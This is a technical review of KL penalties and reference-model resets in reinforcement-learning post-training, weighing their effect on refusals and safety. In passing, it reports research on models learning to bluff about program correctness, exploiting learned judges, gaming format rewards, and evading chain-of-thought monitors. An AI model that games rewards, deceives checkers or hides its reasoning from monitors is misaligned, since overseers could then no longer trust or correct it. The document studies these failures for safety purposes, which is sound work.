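A refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer, so a model can change its behaviour on harmful requests while changing little overall. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 5%, that adds 2.65 nats of KL divergence on a harmful request. It adds less than 0.003 nats to the average over all prompts if one in a thousand is harmful, and nothing if every prompt is a maths question. A long maths response alone can contribute tens of nats.

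A high KL needn't mean lost refusals either. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the activations just before the answer moved a long way even when the model kept refusing. The median shift was 0.84 times the original distance between harmful and harmless requests. Whether the model kept refusing depended on the direction of the movement, which a single measure of distance doesn't capture.

### Measurements during RL

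No 2026 study appears to track refusals, honesty or the readability of reasoning across checkpoints of otherwise identical RL runs with and without a KL penalty. Several studies cover parts of that comparison.

Latif and colleagues measured safety before and after the RL stage of OLMo 3 7B. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, that stage had no KL term. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows the reasoning model's KL divergence from the reference growing gradually during RL. The model came in two versions, Instruct and Think, and each went through SFT, then DPO, then RL:

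| Version and stage | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. So in at least one case, RL without a KL penalty did not make a safety-tuned model less safe by that measure, even though the model drifted from its reference. The RL covered general answer quality and instruction following as well as maths and code, so the result may not hold for RL on maths alone. There is also no matching run with a penalty.

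Harmful answers and refusals also need separate measurements. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed a 1B Llama model through SFT on Alpaca. Between the first and fifth passes over the data, the model complied with harmful requests more often but gave fewer harmful answers. Small models may comply so incoherently that a judge rates the answer harmless.

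*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the best evidence on honesty. It studies the effect of rewarding claims that a checker can't verify. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No test can prove the answer "correct". If training rewards that answer anyway, the model can falsely claim that buggy programs are correct.

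Whether the model learns to bluff depends largely on which answer earns more reward. Suppose a confirmed bug earns 1 and the model's attempts succeed 77% of the time, for an average of 0.77. If a bluff always earns 0.81, bluffing is slightly better at first, but the model may get better at finding bugs before it stops trying. In a logic task with the same ratio of rewards, honesty fell early in all four GRPO runs of a 3B model, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run would be a misleading guide to honesty at the end. When random rewards with the same average replaced the checker, so that improvement earned nothing, honesty collapsed in every run.

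After a collapse on this task, a linear probe trained before RL could still read the correct answer from the model's activations. RL can therefore also change a model's answers without erasing its knowledge of the correct ones, at least when the reward favours the wrong answer. Bottman and Oblomkov compare different rewards, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty would have kept the model honest.

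The evidence on readable reasoning is weaker. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested checkpoints from RL that rewarded cheating. It found that as an OLMo model trained, the share of cases in which a monitor reading the reasoning detected a hidden influence on coding choices fell from 75% to 25%. Detection did not fall as GPT-OSS trained. The samples were small, and detection by a monitor is not quite the same as readability.

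One experiment varied the KL penalty, but it measured reward exploitation rather than refusals. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model with β, the penalty's weight, set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Exploitation, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. This is a reason to doubt that a moderate penalty can make up for a flawed reward, but it doesn't show whether such a penalty preserves refusals that the reward doesn't score.

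Latif and colleagues come closest to comparing safety with and without a restraint on drift. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They used evolution strategies rather than RL, scoring randomly altered copies of the model and moving its weights towards the better ones. Before training, 15.4% of the model's responses were unsafe. Training lowered this to 13.8% without a restraint, and to 9.9% with a pull towards the starting weights. They ran each version only once, and the pull acted on weights rather than on KL divergence. The pull also can't have helped by preserving the starting model's refusals, since that model was the least safe of the three. It may instead have kept the model from overfitting to its 30 training prompts.

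## ProRL: keeping the penalty and resetting the reference

A pull towards the starting weights helped in Latif and colleagues' small experiment, but a model learning long reasoning also needs to be able to move away from them. Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tries to allow for both by keeping a KL penalty throughout a long run and periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. These resets let the model keep improving, but after the first one, the objective no longer includes the original model.

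### The recipe

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the models DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses. They used about 136,000 tasks: 40,000 in maths, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in coding and 10,000 in following instructions. Maths and science answers received a reward of 0 or 1. The other tasks gave partial credit, such as the fraction of tests a program passed.

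ProRL uses GRPO's loss with a KL term and two changes from DAPO. It skips questions that the model always or never gets right, and it raises the upper clipping bound further than DAPO does, to 0.4. A token with a probability of 1% could reach 95% in 14 batches, compared with 19 under DAPO. The KL term uses Schulman's estimate, with its coefficient β set to 0.0001.

Training took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks. The paper mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but even 200,000 steps in three weeks would leave only about nine seconds per step, so a "step" here may be smaller than a full round of sampling and training.

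### Why Nvidia kept the penalty

DAPO's developers argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. *Scaling Up RL* says this mostly applies to base models. Nvidia's starting model could already write coherent chains of thought, so there was reason to keep the trained model close to it. The Interconnects review had already made a similar point about instruct models.

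Nvidia kept the penalty to stabilize training and keep the output varied, not for safety. The researchers compared GRPO with β at zero and at 0.0001, and also tested DAPO's higher clipping bound and an entropy bonus like Skywork's. With no intervention, the randomness of the output fell sharply early in training. The penalty, the higher clipping bound and the entropy bonus each reduced the fall, and the final recipe combined the first two. Even a tiny penalty can therefore affect training, but the researchers didn't run the whole recipe without it, so the penalty's contribution to the final scores is unknown.

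Skywork's researchers, who started from larger models in the same DeepSeek series, had also found that a fixed reference model limited progress in a long training run. They dropped the KL penalty, while Nvidia kept it and reset the reference.

### When the reference was reset

Nvidia did not reset on a fixed schedule. The researchers watched validation scores, response length, entropy and KL divergence, and stepped in when scores fell or stopped improving. Training ended up as eight consecutive runs:

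| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, responses up to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then fell near the end |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that failed to end properly | Responses became shorter, and gains levelled off |
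| 6 and 7 | Two resets, and 32 responses per question instead of 16 | Scores and response length rose |
| 8 | Responses up to 16,000 tokens, 16 per question | Small gains in hard maths, larger ones elsewhere |

Nvidia's explanation for the resets is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as the policy moves away, which makes the updates smaller. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes standard runs as stalling after a few hundred steps for this reason. With β at 0.0001, that is a little surprising. The survey gives the factor that multiplies each token's gradient, which for fresh samples is

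A + β ( π₀/π − 1 )

where A is the advantage, and π₀ and π are the token's probabilities under the reference and the policy. If the policy has made a token more likely than the reference did, the KL part lies between −0.0001 and 0, which is negligible next to an advantage of about 1. It reaches 1 only when the reference gives the token some 10,000 times the policy's probability. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but a response has thousands of tokens, and Nvidia sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A few of them could produce the sudden jumps in KL that the researchers saw. The paper doesn't compare the sizes of the two gradients, so this remains a guess.

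The direct evidence for resets comes from the end of Run 1. When the researchers continued that run without a reset, its score on a set of competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. But each reset also cleared the state of the optimiser, AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients to set the size of each update. Clearing these averages could stabilise training by itself. Later resets often coincided with other changes too, such as more responses per question. The experiment therefore supports the intervention as a whole, but doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

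The finished model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, improved on its starting model by an average of 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The paper's results section gives slightly higher figures for maths, science and instruction following. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The validation set included parts of the test benchmarks, among them AIME 2024, so the researchers' decisions about when to intervene in training may have slightly inflated the final scores.

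### DeepSeek-R1's schedule

DeepSeek reset the reference before Nvidia did, and on a regular schedule. Its main experiment was R1-Zero, and the Qwen2.5-32B run that other groups tried to reproduce was a smaller version of it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. At 512 responses per step, this divided the run into 26 stages of about 205,000 responses each.

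They gave the same reason as Nvidia for updating the reference. Over thousands of steps the policy can move far from its first reference, and updating the reference balances room to explore against stability. They also said the penalty belongs in the loss rather than the reward, because a penalty in the reward adds up over the tokens of a response and can discourage the long answers that reasoning models need to learn.

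R1 itself began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Its first RL stage used the same β and the same 400-step interval. DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10 in that stage, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold within a batch before clipping took effect. The KL penalty was therefore the main explicit limit on the policy's movement, and it returned to zero every 400 steps when the reference was reset to the current policy.

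### What a reset gives up

The cost is easiest to see in a toy model. Let the policy be a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and let training shift its mean. The KL divergence between two such distributions with means a and b is (a − b)²/2. Suppose each stage shifts the mean by v and ends with a reset. The divergence within a stage never exceeds v²/2, but after K stages the mean has moved by Kv, and the divergence from the original is

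(Kv)² / 2 = K² · v²/2

With v = 1, each stage moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference. After ten stages, the policy is 50 nats from the original reference, ten times the 5 nats obtained by adding up the stages.

The KL-penalised objective behaves in exactly this way if the reward increases in proportion to the policy's output. The best policy then has its mean 1/β away from the reference. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the mean stops after moving by 1. With the same β and a reset after each of ten stages, it moves by 10, as far as it would with a fixed reference and β = 0.1. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, t perfectly optimised stages in effect divide β by t, as they do with Zhang's penalty towards the sampler.

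The total reaches 50 nats only if every stage pushes the policy in the same direction. If the ten shifts were at right angles, the total would be only 5 nats, and if they cancelled out, the policy would end where it began. A 0/1 reward also limits how far perfect optimisation would move the policy, since a model that starts at 20% correct needs to move only 1.61 nats to be always correct. Real training can move it further, because it is imperfect and also changes things that the reward doesn't measure.

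A reset builds these side effects into the reference. Suppose a model's refusal rate on some prompts falls from 95% to 85% during the first stage. If the penalty covers those prompts, a fixed reference pulls the model back towards 95%. After a reset, the reference is a model that refuses 85% of the time, and returning to 95% would incur a penalty of about 0.05 nats. If the penalty covers only maths questions, as it usually does, neither reference directly protects the refusals, but the fixed one at least keeps the weights tied to those of a model that refused 95% of the time.

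Resetting the reference probably removed little protection in ProRL, because the penalty was so weak. In the plain objective with a β of 0.0001, a KL divergence of 50 nats from the reference subtracts only 0.005 from the reward. Resetting would matter more for a developer who used a stronger penalty and relied on it to preserve safety training.

Resets also make drift harder to notice. The training KL curve measures distance from the current reference, so it drops to zero at each reset. A developer could keep a copy of the original model and occasionally measure divergence from it, including on harmful requests, without adding that divergence back to the loss.

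### Why resets help training

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether resetting the reference does more than weaken the penalty in RLHF. One version reset the reference at each iteration, and another kept the first reference but divided β by the iteration number. Both have the same best policy if every iteration is fully optimised. Lowering β worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resetting the reference. The researchers argue that a recent reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable, whereas a weak pull towards the first model doesn't.

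Huang and colleagues have a different explanation, based on how often the model produces the best response. Suppose a prompt has a best answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of one-sixth, a good answer with a reward of 0.9 and a probability of two-thirds, and a worthless answer with a probability of one-sixth. A small policy-gradient step raises the average reward but slightly lowers the probability of the best answer, because the good answer is much more common and gains probability faster. Huang and colleagues prove that the drop can be much larger by constructing a case in which the best answer starts at a probability of at least one-sixth and becomes so rare that the model needs an exponentially large number of steps to recover it.

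A penalty towards a fixed reference doesn't prevent this. The policy can get close to the maximum reward only if β is small, and a small β does little until the best answer has almost disappeared. With resets, β can be large in each stage, so every stage is a small and fairly easy problem, and the improvements accumulate. If each stage is solved accurately enough, for most prompts the model keeps producing the best answers at least half as often as the original model did.

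This is a good argument for resets, but it fits ProRL only partly. With a 0/1 reward, the average reward on a prompt is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. The problem can arise only with graded rewards, which ProRL had for code, puzzles and instructions but not for maths. The theory also requires a strong penalty in every stage, but Nvidia's was very weak. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the responses that the reward ranks highest, so refusals can disappear if the reward doesn't account for them.

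The same analysis complicates Lambert's description of the Kimi models as having no reference model. Huang and colleagues point out that Moonshot's loss for Kimi K2 fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the latest sampler to the reward. This implicitly pulls the new policy towards the sampler, so in effect the reference resets at every iteration.

### Advice to keep the original reference

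Some practitioners would respond to Nvidia's warning signs in the opposite way. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a failure called reference drift. The reward keeps rising and the KL divergence from the reference grows without limit, but scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward and the penalty being too weak to stop it.

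The book recommends a β of at least 0.001, ten times Nvidia's value. It warns that refreshing the reference changes what the KL divergence means. If the reference is there to preserve the base model's abilities, Verma advises developers to keep it fixed, and to raise β or stop earlier. (The chapter's own summary still lists a refresh every 100 steps or so among the remedies, without this warning.)

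Nvidia reset the reference model when validation scores fell or the KL divergence jumped. Whether a reset is the better response depends on the cause. It can help if the optimiser has become unstable or the penalty is blocking useful learning. If the policy has begun to exploit the reward, a reset makes the exploit part of the new reference, unless the developer goes back to a snapshot from before the decline.

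Following Verma's advice can also limit the gains from training. Skywork's researchers found that a fixed reference with β at 0.001 held back their second stage, and stopping ProRL after its first run would have lost the later gains. The book draws on practical experience rather than a controlled comparison, and its held-out tests measure ability rather than safety. Still, the reasoning is sound for a developer whose starting model has safety training, because only the original reference contains the behaviour that the penalty is supposed to preserve.

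### Averaged references and second references

A reference can also move gradually. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, used an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. Every 10 steps, they updated the reference as follows:

reference weights ← 0.99 · reference weights + 0.01 · policy weights

They started from the same 1.5B model as Nvidia, and their method averaged 52.8% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for ordinary GRPO. On search tasks with a 3B model, the averaged reference raised the mean score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the KL divergence more precisely then raised it to 42.3%, a larger gain than moving the reference had produced.

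An averaged reference always contains some of the original model, but the share shrinks quickly. At Zhang and Ba's setting, it halves about every 690 steps and is below 1% after 5,000. Their equations for the gap between policy and reference also show how this affects drift. Suppose the reward pushes the policy by 1 unit per step and the penalty pulls it back by 1% of its distance from the reference. With a fixed reference, the policy stops 100 units away. If the reference is instead a moving average of the policy, updated at every step with a coefficient of 0.99, the gap settles at 50 units and the policy keeps moving at half a unit per step while the reward pushes. After 1,000 steps, it is about 525 units from where it started. Averaging smooths and slows the movement but doesn't limit it. Zhang and Ba's stability condition also applies to the gap, not to the distance from the original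 model.

A firmer link to the start would need a second reference that never moves. The objective would then have two penalties:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β₁ · KL(π ‖ π_recent) − β₂ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the toy model with a normal distribution, setting β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0.25 and resetting only the recent reference moves the mean by 0.8 in the first stage and by less in each later stage. After ten stages the policy is 6.4 nats from the original, compared with 50 when the recent reference is the only one, and it never gets beyond 8. The recent reference limits how fast the policy moves, while the original limits how far it can go and how much reward it can gain.

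This calculation doesn't show how well two penalties would work in a large model. But another advantage of the second penalty is that it can use different prompts from the first. A developer could apply the recent reference to maths and the original to harmful requests, where the aim is to stay close to the original and there is no reasoning gain to lose. Kumar and colleagues' success with a restraint on random tokens gives some reason to think this could work. The developer would need extra memory for the second reference and some extra sampling.

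### Safety results

*Scaling Up RL* reports no safety tests, only benchmarks for maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The finished Nemotron model often gave harmful answers in Yong and Bach's tests, but the distilled model that Nvidia started from was already unsafe in Latif and colleagues' tests. Keeping the reference fixed would therefore have preserved few refusals, so we can learn little from ProRL about how resets would affect a model with strong safety training.

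DeepSeek tested R1's safety on its own set of 1,120 questions, without the external filter that its public service uses. R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The gap was widest for questions about harm to people, at 32.5% against 17.5%, and there was almost no gap for questions about discrimination. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and noted that R1 had not had extensive safety training.

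This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resets either, because DeepSeek did not publish a run with a fixed reference. It also trained R1 from V3's base model and not from the chat model, so R1 didn't start with the chat model's refusals and couldn't lose them. DeepSeek relied on rewards for safety instead. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 labelled examples and used preference-based rewards, including for harmlessness, in the last 400 steps of R1's second RL stage.

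## Small fixed penalties: what was found when they were kept

ProRL combined a very small KL penalty with resets of the reference model. Other groups kept the reference fixed and compared runs of the same model with different values of β or no penalty. Their results vary widely. In one project, training collapsed without a penalty of β = 0.0001, while in another, removing a penalty of β = 0.001 made almost no difference. Differences in tasks and models explain some of this variation. The code may explain more, because the usual GRPO penalty term does not have the correct gradient for the objective.

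### Runs with and without the penalty

The sharpest difference comes from training on video. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach small Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about filmed rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. Training collapsed easily with β at zero but was stable at 0.0001. After training, the 2B model scored 35.4% on a benchmark of such questions, up from 23.3%.

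The evidence of collapse is a curve of the format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags. The comparison comes from a different version of the set-up than the one used for the best model, which had no format reward because its prompt asked only for a short answer. Liao and colleagues suggest the result may be specific to this kind of task. The penalty also didn't stop the model from gaming the reward. Some responses had an empty reasoning block followed by an answer, and when the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its responses with extra tags.

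*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower decline. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an instruct model that accepts images, on visual maths and science questions. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher at most checkpoints on MathVista, a test of maths with images. Later its score began to fall, while the run with the penalty kept improving. The run with the penalty also did better on general image benchmarks and varied less between checkpoints.

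The researchers attribute the late decline to forgetting. The weaker general scores fit that explanation, though unstable training could also have contributed. Stopping both runs early would have made the penalty look purely harmful.

Hong and colleagues then made β depend on difficulty. If d is the share of sampled responses to a question that are wrong, a correct response gets the penalty coefficient

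β · (1 − exp( e·(d − 1) )), with e ≈ 2.718

A correct response gets 74% of the usual penalty when half the responses are right, but only 16% when one in sixteen is. Wrong responses keep the full penalty. The idea is that the reference model is a poor guide on questions it can rarely answer. This change and a second one that discourages long wrong answers together raised scores on MathVista from 57.8% to 66.2%, and on MMMU, a general test, from 47.6% to 48.9%.

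In text-only maths, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, found almost no difference. They trained the base model Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps with three different rewards, each with and without the penalty. Their own "self-aligned" reward favours answers that would be much less likely without the question. The figures are average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, where the model started at 41.5%:

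| Reward | β = 0.001 (%) | β = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Correctness and short answers | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 54.1 | 53.3 |

The differences are below one point and go in both directions, so they could easily be noise. Han and colleagues infer that the models trained without a penalty did not move far from the base model. Similar scores can't establish that, since two equally accurate policies can answer in very different ways.

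The two projects that found a benefit trained vision-language models, which forgot more than text models in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The text-only result is closer to that of the Princeton comparison, where removing the penalty usually changed little. None of the three projects reports whether its models still refused harmful requests.

### When the reward itself favours refusals

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, varied β while training models to refuse. Their method, SIRL, uses the fact that chat models' next-word predictions tend to be more certain when they refuse than when they give a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy per token was 0.48 in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. SIRL rewards low entropy, so it needs no labels or separate judge. The researchers trained with GRPO on 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset and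 tested the models against 20 kinds of jailbreak.

The model used in the comparison of β values isn't named, but the scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HumanEval tests coding.

| β | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3 | 70.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7 | Fell by 5.6 points | Fell by 3.7 points |
| 0.001 | 99.1 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
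| 0.005 | 98.3 | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 93.6 | Not stated | Not stated |

The penalty preserved both the strengths and the weaknesses of the reference model. A β of 0.005 maintained its strong reasoning and coding abilities. However, about one in six jailbreaks succeeded against the reference model, and a strong penalty preserved some of that vulnerability. At β = 0.01, 6.4% of attacks succeeded, about 21 times as many as at 0.0001. A developer who wants a model to become safer than its reference therefore has a reason to weaken the penalty on harmful requests, while one who trains a well-protected model on maths has a reason to strengthen it.

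The highest refusal rate was not necessarily the best result. Shen and colleagues interpret the losses at β = 0.0001 as overfitting to refusals, and report that their models occasionally refused harmless questions late in training.

### Different strengths in different domains

β need not be the same for every prompt. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single RL stage, to avoid the forgetting that separate stages can cause. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and a weak penalty or none can give better results in maths. The passage doesn't give the coefficients or the results behind this advice.

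The rewards may partly explain the difference. Reasoning and agent tasks used rules to score the outcome, while general tasks used a reward model that graded each response against criteria written for that prompt. A policy can exploit a learned grader more easily than an exact checker, so a penalty would be more useful on general tasks.

When a mixed run drops the penalty only on maths, the penalty on other prompts can still counteract side effects of the maths updates. DAPO trained only on maths, so it had no other prompts on which to keep a penalty. DeepSeek's advice about maths is therefore weak support for dropping the penalty from a maths-only run.

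### What the penalty in the code does

Even with β set above zero, training can apply a different penalty from the one in the objective. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trace this to a confusion between estimating the KL divergence and reducing it. Training uses only the gradient of the estimate, which can be wrong even when the estimate is correct on average.

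As before, ρ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. When the samples come from the current policy, each version of the penalty multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by some factor. A positive factor lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it. The last two columns give the factor for a token whose probability training has moved from 5% to 95%, or from 95% to 5%.

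| Penalty in the code | Factor | 5% to 95% | 95% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | −log ρ | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| Log-ratio as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schulman's estimate as a loss (GRPO) | 1 − ρ | 0.95 | −18 |

Putting the log-ratio in the reward, as older RLHF did, gives the correct gradient for the KL penalty, and so does using half the squared log-ratio as a loss. Using the plain log-ratio as a loss has no useful effect, because it pushes down every sampled token equally, whatever probability the reference model gives it. Since probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel on average. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with β set to 0.5, where the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty.

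GRPO's version does restrain the policy, but with the unevenness already seen in ProRL: weakly for tokens that have become more likely, and without limit for those the policy has almost abandoned. Averaged over every possible token, the result is

average of (1 − ρ) ∇log π = −Σ π₀ ∇log π

which is the gradient of the KL divergence from reference to policy, the opposite direction from the one in the objective. That direction should in theory suit the preservation of refusals, because it rises steeply when the policy gives up something the reference often did.

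However, the penalty is computed only from sampled responses. Suppose the reference opens with a refusal 95% of the time on some prompt and the policy now does so 0.1% of the time. A group of 64 responses has about a 6% chance of containing at least one refusal. In most groups, the penalty consists only of the weak push against the new behaviour. When a refusal appears, its factor is −949. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes such updates as noisy and says they can build up, lowering the quality of later samples and making training unstable.

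In the same maths experiments, the squared loss kept the policy closer to the reference than GRPO's version did and gave steadier rewards. These experiments used a β of 0.5, which is hundreds of times larger than in most reasoning recipes, so the difference may usually be much smaller, except on the occasional extreme token.

A second error appears when the samples come from an earlier version of the model, as they do after several updates on one batch or in asynchronous training. GRPO's reward term corrects for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's KL term omits this weight. Suppose the reference model complies with a request 5% of the time, while the trained model complied 30% of the time when it generated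 the batch and complies 50% of the time now. The true KL divergence from the reference is 0.83 nats, but the unweighted estimate is 0.60 because the batch contains too few compliant responses.

The corrected term is w(ρ − 1 − log ρ). Both w and ρ change with the policy, so differentiating gives

w(ρ − 1 − log ρ) ∇log π + w(1 − ρ) ∇log π = −w log ρ ∇log π

The unwanted parts cancel and leave the correct gradient. This works even when the samples are fresh and w equals 1, provided the code differentiates w instead of treating it as a constant. DeepSeek used the same correction for V3.2. Putting the penalty in the reward avoids the problem, because PPO's ratio already applies to the whole reward.

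Zhang and colleagues report that their corrected method beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME 2024 and 2025. They also changed the clipping and updated the reference periodically, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone. But the result shows that a method with KL regularisation can outperform a leading method without it, which weakens the argument that good maths scores require β = 0.

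### How much change a KL budget permits

Even a correctly computed penalty may allow more change than its size suggests. Suppose the reference misbehaves in 0.1% of its responses to a certain prompt. The policy can raise that rate to p with the least divergence by making all bad responses more likely in the same proportion and all others less likely. The KL divergence is then

p log( p / 0.001 ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / 0.999 )

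| KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 6.9 | 100% |

A divergence of 0.1 nats, which would be very small for a reasoning run, still allows a 37-fold increase in the rate of misbehaviour. An average of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible on a training curve, but over an 8,000-token response it adds up to 80 nats, more than eleven times what it would take to make misbehaviour certain. In practice, most of that divergence may come from harmless changes in wording or method.

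Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the budget that a given β allows. Let p₀ be the share of responses that the checker accepts at the start, and p the share later in training. The policy starts at the reference, so the objective begins at p₀. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the objective, which means that p − β·KL stays at or above p₀. Since p can't exceed 1,

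KL ≤ (1 − p₀) / β

For a model that starts with 20% of its answers accepted, the limit on drift is 20 nats at DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, 800 nats at 0.001 and 8,000 nats at 0.0001. A real run may stay far below these limits, but the last two are so high that they guarantee almost nothing. Guaranteeing at most 0.1 nats would require a β of 8. Under the plain objective, the best success rate at that β is 22%, up from 20%, so the model would learn almost no maths.

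The analysis then converts this limit into a limit on how much behaviour can change, using the inequality that Luo and colleagues applied to forgetting. At 0.1 nats, the rate of any behaviour can change by up to 22 percentage points. For behaviour that starts at a rate of 0.1%, the exact calculation above gives a much tighter limit because it accounts for how rare the behaviour was.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can't ensure that a policy moves toward correct answers. If a checker accepts two kinds of response, A and B, training proceeds in exactly the same way whether only A is correct or only B is, because the rewards, the reference and the penalty are the same in both cases. An update that removes wrong answers in one case removes right answers in the other. No method that relies only on the policy, the reference and the checker can therefore guarantee fewer accepted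 errors without losing correct answers.

The researchers used Qwen2-0.5B to demonstrate the underlying problem on a digit-replacement task. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. The researchers first trained the model on 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the checker would accept, and 40% that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

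If a reference matched that mixture exactly, a policy that was always correct would be 1.20 nats away from it, as would a policy that always copied the hint. A policy that split evenly between the two would be only 0.51 nats away. With a small β and perfect optimisation, the penalised policy would therefore be correct about half the time. That would be a large improvement on 2.2%, but the penalty would only preserve the reference's balance between right answers and accepted errors.

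Checking some of the accepted responses worked better. The researchers checked a random quarter of them for actual correctness and added an update that made the errors they found less likely. The share of correct answers rose to 95.2%. Checking a sample of responses for harmful content would likewise add information to training that neither a maths checker nor a KL penalty can supply.

### Penalties measured on harmful requests

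None of the four projects that varied β combined a reward for maths with a KL penalty on harmful requests. SIRL comes closest because its penalty applied to prompts from a safety dataset, but its reward applied to the same prompts and was meant to produce refusals.

In one of SIRL's control experiments, Shen and colleagues reversed the reward so that it favoured high entropy and therefore tended to favour harmful answers. The share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted fell from 84.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's share fell from 84.7% to 76.3%. These runs presumably used the same β as the main ones, 0.001. The penalty did not prevent the decline, even though the reference was the safer model and the penalty covered safety prompts.

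A maths reward is a different case, because it gives the model nothing for complying with a harmful request. The penalty on those requests can then be far stronger than a penalty on maths. The argument for the KL limit still works if the reward comes from maths and the divergence is measured on harmful requests. For a model that starts at 20% in maths and complies with 5% of harmful requests, the limits are:

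| β on harmful requests | KL limit (nats) | Highest possible compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 8% |

A β of 10 would stop nearly all learning if the penalty were applied to maths questions, but it need not if the penalty were applied to harmful requests, provided the network can improve at maths without changing its refusals much. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic runs suggest that maths ability and refusals can be connected, and in a model like theirs a strong penalty on harmful requests might slow learning in maths. The limits also assume exact gradients. In a real run, a large β would multiply the noise in GRPO's estimate, so the choice of estimator would matter more than it does at a β of 0.001.

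The extra computation could be modest, because refusals are usually much shorter than chains of reasoning. A developer could also save the reference model's refusals before training and keep raising their probability during the run, which is in effect SFT on the model's own earlier refusals. This reduces the KL divergence from reference to policy, so it would penalise the loss of refusals even after the policy had stopped producing them. It also would not require keeping the reference model in memory.

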